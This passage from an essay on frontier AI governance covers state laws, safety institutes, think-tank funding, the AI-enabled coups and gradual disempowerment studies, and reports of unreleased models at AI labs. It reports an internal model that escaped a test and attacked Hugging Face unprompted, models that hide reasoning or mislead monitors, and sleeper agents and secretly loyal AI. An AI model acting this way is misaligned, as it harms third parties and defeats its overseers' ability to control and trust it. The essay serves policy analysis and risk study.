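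The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test and, without being told to, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On a plain reading of California's law, a company would have to report such an attack only if it caused injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's internal risk summaries might mention the attack, but the public can't demand to see them.

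The fines are small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Bad publicity or a court order might worry the developer more, but private citizens in New York and Illinois can't use these laws to sue. The laws give governments more information about frontier AI and leave most safety decisions with the companies.

### Who shaped the rules

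Companies that must now obey frontier AI laws helped develop the idea of regulating frontier AI. Of the 24 people who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Four listed GovAI. Government, industry and the research groups that advise both were recruiting from the same small group of people. Among the OpenAI contributors, Cullen O'Keefe had earlier worked on the Windfall Clause, and Jade Leung had helped build GovAI and later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute.

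Technology companies and their trade groups disagreed about California's SB 53. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists Anthropic as a supporter, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and three other business associations wanted amendments. This division is evidence against the simple claim that big AI companies wrote the law to keep out competitors. So is the bill's revenue threshold, which spares small developers from most of the compliance work.

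But the law required little of the companies that supported it. The legislature notes in its opening findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made this mandatory, so Anthropic could support it without changing much. A rule that stopped a release Anthropic wanted to make would have been a better test of the company's independence from commercial interests.

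Lobbying and negotiation also weakened the later bills. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and reduced the fines. In Illinois, legislators kept the audits but amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The clearer rules for auditors could improve the audits, but the delay mainly helps the companies.

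### From safety institutes to security institutes

Governments needed their own experts to check what companies told them. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart within the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institutes test models and study their risks, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

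In early 2025, Leicht traced both the British institute and the summit to repeated meetings between prominent safety advocates and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. The people who could explain it also told them about the dangers and recommended policies. This is close to what Dafoe hoped for when he wrote of trusted experts "in the room". It also supports the objection about who decides, because critics with other priorities didn't have the same access.

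That influence didn't last. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) says the new remit focused on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The article objects that worrying only about misuse is like worrying about who flies an aeroplane but not whether it is safe. The institute did keep some of its earlier interests, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million alignment research programme, so people worried about discrimination lost more from the change than people worried about extinction.

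The Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It returned to safety in September 2026 with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. If they do, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies can withdraw from their promises, and no legislature debated the terms.

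### Fellowships, think tanks and campaign money

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks, through a fellowship programme at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to distant catastrophes, and worried about licensing rules that could protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had close ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

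Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon ran the programme independently and didn't promote particular policies. Such fellowships aren't unusual in Washington. TechCongress, which Anderljung and colleagues call a promising way to give government more expertise, also places technologists with members of Congress. These fellowships can reduce companies' influence on lawmakers, because an office without its own specialist has to rely more on lobbyists.

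The reply addresses whether the funder gave orders, but the funder may never have needed to. Open Philanthropy also supported think tanks that wrote AI policy papers and training programmes that prepared people for policy jobs. A congressional office could therefore choose its fellow freely and still hear mostly from people one foundation had helped train. That is a reason for more sources of funding, even if every fellow was honest and competent.

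In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND defended its independence. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had publicly called for a licensing regime, according to Anderljung and colleagues, but the order only required companies to report large training runs and safety tests. The network evidently influenced the order, though it didn't get everything its best-placed member had recommended.

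By 2026, groups trying to influence AI policy were spending money on elections. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a Democratic primary in New York in which Public First, a network of political committees linked to the AI safety movement, supported Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A rival group, Leading the Future, spent heavily to defeat him. Bores lost, despite support that Leicht puts at $19 million. Leicht thinks such contests frighten politicians away from AI altogether, and expects far more money to enter politics as AI company employees get rich from selling shares.

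Leicht wants those donors to pay for many competing organisations instead of the handful that now speak for AI safety in Washington. For example, the best-known safety groups attacked a bill from two members of Congress that offered a federal version of the state laws in return for overriding many other state rules on AI. Leicht thinks some donors would have supported that bargain. More organisations would give politicians more arguments to choose from, but AI company employees would still be paying for them. Leicht admits that the plan may seem "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist" and replies that the money is coming anyway. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't explain why people who earned fortunes from AI should have so much influence over its regulation.

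### Whose idea of safety

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called *AI safety on whose terms?* They argued that technical work on controlling AI is not enough to make it safe. A system that does exactly what its owner wants can still harm people if the owner has bad aims or too much power. They wanted researchers to study AI together with the people and institutions around it. They also argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks and harms matter and which values AI should serve.

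Governance researchers can answer part of this criticism. Anderljung and colleagues wanted academics, ethicists and consumer representatives to help write safety standards, and listed legitimacy as a quality of a good test. They also cited surveys in which 52 per cent of Americans in 2022, and 70 per cent in 2023, supported a regulator that would approve some AI systems in advance. On advance approval, the experts' strictest proposal was closer to public opinion than the laws that followed. Leicht cautions, however, that voters who say they support AI safety rules seldom rank the subject among their priorities.

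The laws give the public only a limited role. Elected legislatures passed them, which counts against the charge that a few experts decide everything. But companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish, and reports of critical incidents are exempt from public-records rules. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides for an annual report of anonymised totals, starting in 2028, so a citizen could learn, for example, that there had been four serious incidents but not which company was responsible.

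Khlaaf and West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, make the complaint about experts in more detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who developed early methods for analysing the risks of power stations. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the size of a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

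Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over both jobs. They say these groups use the idea of an arms race and speculation about extinction to speed up military use of AI while lowering the standards that weapons and infrastructure normally have to meet. The first claim fits the state laws well, since they leave each company to decide how much risk is too much. The second is less fair to the safety movement as a whole. Some people who invoke a race do want faster military adoption, but Scher and colleagues, for example, fear extinction and propose banning the most advanced systems everywhere.

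A numerical limit would also be hard to apply. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems causing mass deaths. Elected legislators could still decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the technical work to engineers. They might require a company to publish its own risk estimate, explain how uncertain it is and obtain permission if the estimate exceeds a limit set by law.

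### The charge of seeking power

Some of the most direct criticism came from inside the field. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, giving jobs and grants to people who share the community's concerns, recruiting students, and keeping research or model weights secret. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said that this doesn't make the community's members selfish or their plans wrong.

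Ngo thought the AI safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. He also pointed to their focus on elites and their belief that time is short and others won't act until it is too late. Outsiders can't easily tell people who seek power to do good from those who want it for its own sake, so they look at who would end up in control and resist the effort. Ngo saw this resistance in criticism of billionaire philanthropy and in the movement for openly available AI.

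The fellowships, the meetings with Sunak and the campaign spending all fit his description. His comparison with other movements is less certain, because he offers no measurements, and trade associations also raise money, place allies in government and guard information. Seeking influence is an ordinary part of politics, but seeking it in ways the public can't see or reverse needs to be justified.

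Ngo recommended informing the public, designing safeguards against concentrated power and helping competent people into office whether or not they already worried about AI. He also warned against feeling responsible for making everything turn out well, because people who feel that way will try to control others. A later commenter gave the post a score of zero for underestimating how polarised American politics would become. On that view, safety groups can't avoid a fight just by behaving modestly. That may be true, but a movement that expects opponents has even more reason to let them see what it is doing.

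### Security agencies and how to limit them

Critics of emergency powers worry that talk of catastrophe will move AI out of ordinary politics, a process called securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* looked for signs of this in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. The researchers labelled passages by theme and counted how often themes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic".

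These counts suggest that writers who discussed catastrophe were more likely to ask for rules than for weapons, and that military language appeared alongside fear of a rival. They are too few to settle the matter, and counting themes can't show what officials later did. But they support a distinction that critics sometimes miss between the technical organisations in the study, most of which described AI as a danger to all humanity, and government departments, whose descriptions varied with their responsibilities. Biden's executive order, for instance, mostly used the language of risk and regulation.

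By 2026 American practice was much closer to what the critics feared, and Leicht calls it "a licensing regime by executive fiat". Leicht describes how the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its programmes, told OpenAI to delay a release and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market for a time. An executive order made the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, responsible for deciding which models raise national security concerns, and created a voluntary route for the government to see them first. The administration also declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models.

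Anderljung and colleagues wanted legislators to consider a licensing system with published standards and institutional checks. Instead, the government began to delay and block models without a licensing law to limit its power. Researchers who promoted testing before release bear some responsibility, because they helped make this kind of intervention seem normal. But Leicht attributes the government's moves mainly to cyberattacks, theft of models and officials' worries about banks. All of these would alarm a government even if it had never heard of existential risk.

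There is a good case for involving security agencies. They can handle secrets, investigate foreign spies and act quickly, and they have long experience of attacks that AI may now make easier. A company that relies on software filters to block dangerous requests can usually promise only that getting past them will take time. If someone publishes the model's weights, others can train the safeguards out. A company might accept that risk for the sake of sales, but a government that has to protect power stations and hospitals can reasonably demand stronger protection.

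Leicht accepts this case and expects more government control, but thinks intelligence agencies shouldn't exercise it alone. Once information is classified, the agencies can always say that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders can't check that claim. They may also lack the skill. After the attack on Hugging Face, two independent groups, Redwood Research and METR, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and Leicht thinks many safety researchers would have trusted an intelligence agency less with that work.

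Leicht proposes to divide the work. Civilian agencies would keep a role in testing, so that Congress could oversee it. Whistleblowers would have stronger protection, including in companies that work with the military. A body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but can't issue regulations, would investigate serious incidents. Leicht also wants Congress to pass at least a basic law soon, because legislators who wait for a disaster tend to give the executive more power, as they did with the Patriot Act. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

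This is a better answer to the objection about emergency powers than Bostrom gave in 2019, because it specifies which institutions would check the agencies. But it relies heavily on outside evaluators, who belong to the small field whose influence critics already dispute. Redwood, for example, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois will check auditors for conflicts of interest and have their audit results published. A federal law could extend those rules to evaluators who work for the government and require them to name their donors as well as their clients.

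## Research on AI-enabled seizures of power and gradual loss of human influence

Whistleblowers, auditors and courts can restrain a government only if some of the people who work for it are willing to talk, refuse orders or resign. In 2025, researchers concerned with existential risk published two long studies of what might happen once AI systems did those people's jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* examines deliberate seizures of power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* examines a slow, unplanned loss of human influence. Both consider why powerful people have had to share power, so they are closer to the critics' subject than research on chips or treaties is.

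### Why rulers have needed other people

Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. (Tom Davidson is not the Davidson who wrote *Extinctiopolitics*.) *AI-Enabled Coups* starts from the observation that even dictators can't rule alone. They need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these groups can withdraw its help, so power is spread through society to some extent even where the law gives it all to one person.

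Tom Davidson explained how coups succeed in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore have to make it look as if they have already won. They may capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Or they may call the senior officers together, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each officer concludes that the rest support it. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government.

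The same logic protects established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies. Rulers also need cooperation after a coup. Tom Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back.

Elected leaders more often gain excessive power step by step, by filling courts and legislatures with their supporters. Tom Davidson's fullest example in the interview was Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to an authoritarian state by 2020. He also mentioned Hungary, and said that many commentators saw the same process in the United States. A leader who does this still depends on judges, officials and party members, and has to give them reasons to cooperate.

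### Three ways AI could remove the need

Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed "robust totalitarianism" first among the dangers but gave it little priority. Forethought identifies three risk factors for a similar danger, each of which would let a ruler do without human helpers.

One risk is an AI workforce that is loyal to a leader. Suppose an army facing a foreign threat hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturer trains them to follow the law and to obey the president, but doesn't specify which comes first. If the president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots will carry it out, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Tom Davidson pointed out that the American constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and doesn't mention robots. A literal reading might therefore allow an army of machines that obey the president alone, although this would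 defeat the purpose of dividing control over the military.

Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive might replace a company's engineers with AI systems and order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty, until a later version controlled weapons. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. But in April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because the work would involve many people. The danger grows as AI takes over more of that work.

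The last is exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a leading project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies by 2030. If these copies ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as most employees work, they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption may be far too optimistic, but even a thousandth of the lower figure is 5 million workers, about 38 times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce as given in *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar 2025).

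Access to the most capable AI could narrow in two ways. Rising costs, a decisive lead in automated research or a government takeover could reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Inside a company, managers might restrict dangerous models to fewer employees, or replace those employees with AI, while senior executives insist on keeping their own access. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties harder to find, since outside auditors would have weaker tools.

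### Routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power using military AI. A president or general could exploit a badly designed chain of command. A developer could activate a secret loyalty in the AI. Someone with the best hacking tools could disable some of an army's robots and take control of others. Or a company could build its own force. In the scenario for the last route, a government tries to break up a very rich AI company, and the chief executive orders robot factories to produce thousands of small drones, which attack the country's leaders.

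The first three routes require armies to have deployed many fully autonomous weapons. The private-army route doesn't, but it requires an industrial lead that no company has ever had. There are few precedents for corporate coups. American fruit companies helped overthrow governments in poor countries, as Tom Davidson noted in the interview, but they needed human soldiers.

The more ordinary routes seem more plausible because leaders have used them without AI. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they don't have enough staff. With unlimited AI inspectors, a president could have the tax office examine every opponent's accounts in detail and leave supporters alone. AI could also replace the officials who would have refused to take part or told a newspaper. Courts and voters may not recognise this route until late because it requires no robots or sudden takeover.

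How soon any of this becomes possible depends on which abilities AI develops first. Tom Davidson thought AI was already almost as persuasive as the most persuasive people, based on studies he recalled only in outline. He expected strategic planning to take longer than coding or mathematics, because developers can check a proof automatically but can't easily check whether a political plan would have worked.

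### Safeguards and the people who could remove them

Forethought wants AI companies to prohibit models from helping with coups in their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Models would have to obey the law and refuse to insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would examine the models, the training data and the code. Security would have to work even against the chief executive. For instance, different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering could be detected.

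Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent projects and make sure that nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. It also proposes that AI companies share information about their strongest models with legislators from all major parties. More tentatively, it suggests a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation.

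A rule that AI systems must obey the law is hard to write because a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and the system needs some way to decide between them. Developers could train it to follow a committee's interpretation, but if every military robot did so, the committee could stage a coup. Forethought recommends testing models on a huge range of difficult cases, which would expose mistakes but not settle whose interpretation the models should follow.

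One objection is that the remedies rely on the people they are meant to restrain. Chief executives would approve the rules meant to stop them from staging coups, and a president would oversee the purchase of an army that is supposed to resist a presidential coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also seize power only if it were easy, so a modest obstacle could stop them.

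Forethought adds that everyone has reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. The Windfall Clause relied on similar reasoning and has the same weakness. The head of a leading AI company already has a much better chance of gaining such power than almost anyone else, so the incentive to accept limits may fade long before the limits matter.

Contracts between companies and governments also protect the public only if the two sides don't conspire. Forethought therefore wants legislators, auditors, journalists and allied countries involved too, much as Leicht wants Congress and civilian agencies to share control over AI security. These outsiders have less to gain from a coup, but they have less access to the models and can do less to stop one.

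The safeguards are designed for democracies, as Forethought says. In a dictatorship, robots that always obeyed the law would protect the dictator and would not change sides during an uprising, as soldiers can. An exporter of military AI would have to decide whose law its products should follow.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to seize it. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions can't function without human work. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit influence more important and easier to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

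In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to a competitor whose AI makes decisions faster. Workers also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon take, which makes employers more likely to choose AI.

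Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction.

The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that killed all its followers would usually die with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems could remove this limit by spreading a belief among themselves. A minor example is "Sydney", an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and users found that other companies' models could imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

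In discussing states, Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed taxes and soldiers. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and often pay less attention to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, would need citizens even less. But strong institutions may survive a change in the source of revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

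Kulveit and colleagues also explain how taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could backfire if AI took most jobs. The payments would reduce poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. This would give the government more power over them.

They propose first measuring, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws have become too complex for people to understand. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the gradual loss of human influence.

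### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

| | AI-enabled coups | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A few leaders no longer need human helpers | Economies, culture and states no longer need human work |
| Who brings it about | Company executives, heads of state, military officers | Many companies, officials and consumers following ordinary incentives |
| Who loses power | Everyone outside a small group | Most people, and perhaps everyone |
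| Closest precedents | Military coups; Venezuela | States that live on oil revenue |
| Remedies | Rules for AI, audits, divided command, shared access | Measurement, limits and taxes on AI, stronger democracy |
| Main weakness of the remedies | Leaders may remove them | Those who adopt them may fall behind |

Tom Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, he argues that the convincing versions involve either AI with the wrong goals or power concentrated among a few people. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. He also can't see how Trump, Xi or the heads of AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. They would know what was coming, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI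 follows its makers' intentions is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good argument that some people would stay in charge, but everyone else could still lose out. A family that lives on wages and owns no shares would lose its whole income, even if "humans" as a group still received all income. Tom Davidson accepts this, and thinks the paper's most convincing idea is that markets and culture might concentrate power without anyone grabbing it. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Hadshar described a case in between. Elections continue and voters grow richer, while a handful of wealthy people decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes.

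Tom Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He writes that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that an AI system that really served their interests might govern better. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people who can't understand or overrule a government have no protection if it later stops serving them. Someone who values self-government would object even if the government never stopped serving them.

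He also suggests leaving most of the work until later, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. But the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe weakens people's ability to respond. A strike, for example, cannot stop a factory that AI already runs. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if people can still act on it when it arrives.

### Resistance and the starting point

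In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the objection about causes against this newer research. Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios still assume that technology follows its own course while society merely reacts. In these scenarios, people watch their influence disappear and hardly fight back. In reality, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects similar conflicts between people whose income depends on AI and people who lose work or independence because of it.

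Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect AI-assisted police to predict and prevent it. But workers may organise long before a government has automated its police. Jedlička's examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. The machine-breakers lost, although the Hollywood writers won limits on how studios use AI.

These studies can also be criticized for what they treat as normal. Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want, and in a footnote set aside whether they are just. They concede that even the coffee trade has problems. They also cite Leggett, who argues that corporations already act against human welfare because the law and their shareholders push them towards profit. But they use this argument as background and don't ask what should change now.

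Researchers can legitimately leave the question aside when arguing about where society is heading. They can show that automation would weaken trade unions, for example, without claiming that unions are strong enough today. But the question matters when choosing remedies. Fully preserving the influence people have now would also preserve its unequal distribution. Someone who thinks large companies already have too much power would want to break some of them up or give workers seats on their boards, however AI develops.

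Hadshar pays more attention to the present. She begins her guide for 80,000 Hours, published in April 2025 and updated that December, by noting that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, that the three richest men own over $1 trillion, and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. She calls this a problem in its own right. She then observes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The rest of the guide is about how AI could make things far worse.

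The guide also shows that the field's stated priorities have changed. In its list of the world's most pressing problems, 80,000 Hours now counts extreme power concentration as a core problem, alongside engineered pandemics and power-seeking AI systems, and gradual disempowerment as an emerging priority. Yet Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on power concentration, at a handful of organisations, and fewer still full-time. Because badly executed plans could backfire, she advised most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

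### Coup risk and AI takeover

In the AXRP interview, Tom Davidson ranked coups second in importance to AI takeover, the field's older worry that AI systems with their own goals will seize control. But he thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on coups, because so few people did.

Alignment research is meant to prevent AI takeover, but it could also help a president carry out a coup by making robots more reliable. Tom Davidson replied that the president only has to believe the robots are loyal. If that belief is wrong, the coup still goes ahead and the AI may later remove the president, so a failure of alignment research wouldn't prevent coups. He conceded that coups would become more likely if everyone knew alignment was solved, since leaders would have less reason to fear their own robots.

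A single national project could end the race between companies, spend more on safety and guard its models better. But it would also leave the army with one AI supplier, and nobody outside the project would be skilled enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Control over chips could also centralise development if a government used it to decide who may build the strongest AI. Forethought advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

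Small differences in the estimates can determine whether a single project would raise or lower the total risk. Suppose, as a made-up example, that it would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10 to 6 per cent and raise the chance of a coup from 2 to 5 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk falls by one percentage point. But if the chance of a coup rises to 7 per cent, the total risk rises by one point. Nobody can estimate these chances to within two points, and the officials who would run the project would have a reason to prefer the estimate that favours it.

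Some measures reduce both risks. Auditors who check whether a model is secretly loyal to an executive may also discover that it has goals of its own, and good security stops thieves as well as insiders. But restricting access may reduce one risk while increasing the other, because it keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists but leaves it with a smaller group of people.

### The strongest models stay inside the companies

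On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published a report that allows a partial test of the argument about exclusive access. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than the public ones, and no reliable way to control them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

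This fits part of Forethought's prediction well. In 2025, Forethought expected companies to hold back their most powerful models for safety reasons, without anyone intending to concentrate power, and employees now give safety as the reason. An Anthropic mathematician had already presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude, so people inside the company could do things that outsiders couldn't.

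Other parts of the prediction have not come true so far. Two companies have such models, so neither has a monopoly. Access doesn't seem to be limited to a few executives, since many employees knew enough about the models to worry about them. The models also sometimes hide their reasoning or mislead the people who monitor them, which would make them risky tools for a coup. But a leader might use such a model anyway if it seemed obedient, as Tom Davidson's reply about alignment implies.

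The public learned about all this because employees talked to a journalist. A company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer people who could do so. Forethought complained in 2025 that companies didn't have to tell the public what their internal models could do. California now requires confidential summaries, which inform officials but not voters. IBTimes UK's article on the Axios report (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wanted Americans to hear directly from the worried employees.

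An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It doesn't rule out accidents, and Forethought's argument implies that it doesn't rule out seizures of power either. Yet releasing a model that its makers can't control could be worse. Business Today describes a compromise under which companies would offer the strongest systems only for business, scientific and mathematical uses. More people would have access, but the companies would decide who. Forethought would also give access to auditors, government testers and legislators of different parties, which would make it harder for a company to use its lead against the public. Someone would have to guard all this additional access more carefully as the models become stronger.

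### How well the research answers the critics on causes and interests

*AI-Enabled Coups* goes further than the 2013 race model in explaining who might cause a disaster and why, replacing anonymous "teams" with chief executives, presidents and generals who want more power. It says much less about why armies want autonomous weapons. It treats military competition mainly as a pressure that makes governments hurry, but Transformer's account of lobbying showed that companies selling AI to armies have encouraged that competition. A historian of arms procurement would also ask which contracts, jobs and campaign donations keep such programmes going.

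Kulveit and colleagues look at commercial motives more directly. They observe that AI companies gain from opposing regulation and could use their growing wealth to influence both law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But their claim that those who resist AI will lose to those who don't comes close to the determinism that Cremer and Kemp criticised. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and they call for international coordination, but they don't identify the companies, ministries or investors whose choices would have to change. Jedlička comes closer to identifying them by describing a "tech-industrial complex", President Biden's phrase for the alliance between technology companies and the state, but does so only briefly.

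The evidence on whether the researchers' interests shape their work is mixed. Tom Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research on coups while working for Open Philanthropy, and the people they thank include its former head, Karnofsky, MacAskill and several governance researchers. Yet their work describes the leaders of AI companies as one of the greatest threats to democracy and proposes security measures against them. People who only wanted to please the industry would hardly have chosen that subject. Kulveit and colleagues work mostly outside the old centres in Oxford, Cambridge and California, at institutions that include Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and a British government research agency.

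Forethought's remedies are milder toward AI companies than its diagnosis. Its advice against a single government project would leave frontier AI with several private companies, which those companies would probably prefer. Outside audits and shared access would reduce their secrecy and slow them somewhat, but the same people would still own the models and most of the profits. Forethought may be right that several competing companies are safer than one state monopoly, but it doesn't compare either option with public ownership under several independent boards, or with laws that limit the size of AI companies.

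## Public participation and mass campaigning

Researchers who study coups and gradual disempowerment want to protect ordinary people's influence, but experts chose the questions and the remedies. Organisations that worry about extinction can survey the public, consult them before making a decision, let them make it, or organise them to pressure governments and companies. Surveys and consultations leave the decision with whoever already had it. A campaign can change the outcome, though its founders usually choose what it demands. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to review policy proposals, which would give the public something closer to real power.

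### What surveys have found

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. Forty-one per cent supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it, while 82 per cent thought that AI and robots need careful management. Thirty-one per cent supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, and 27 per cent opposed it. About a third expected such machines to do more harm than good, including 12 per cent who thought the result would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

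The social divide Dafoe mentioned in his slides was wide. Support for AI was 59 per cent among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 33 per cent among those with less than $30,000. The gap was similar between people with programming experience (58 per cent) and those without it (31 per cent).

Respondents also rated 13 problems that AI might cause. Surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties ranked first on importance and likelihood combined. GovAI gave domestic repression a lower priority, then and in 2025. The group may have had good reasons, since people can misjudge which dangers are most serious. But it could keep its own priorities whatever the survey found.

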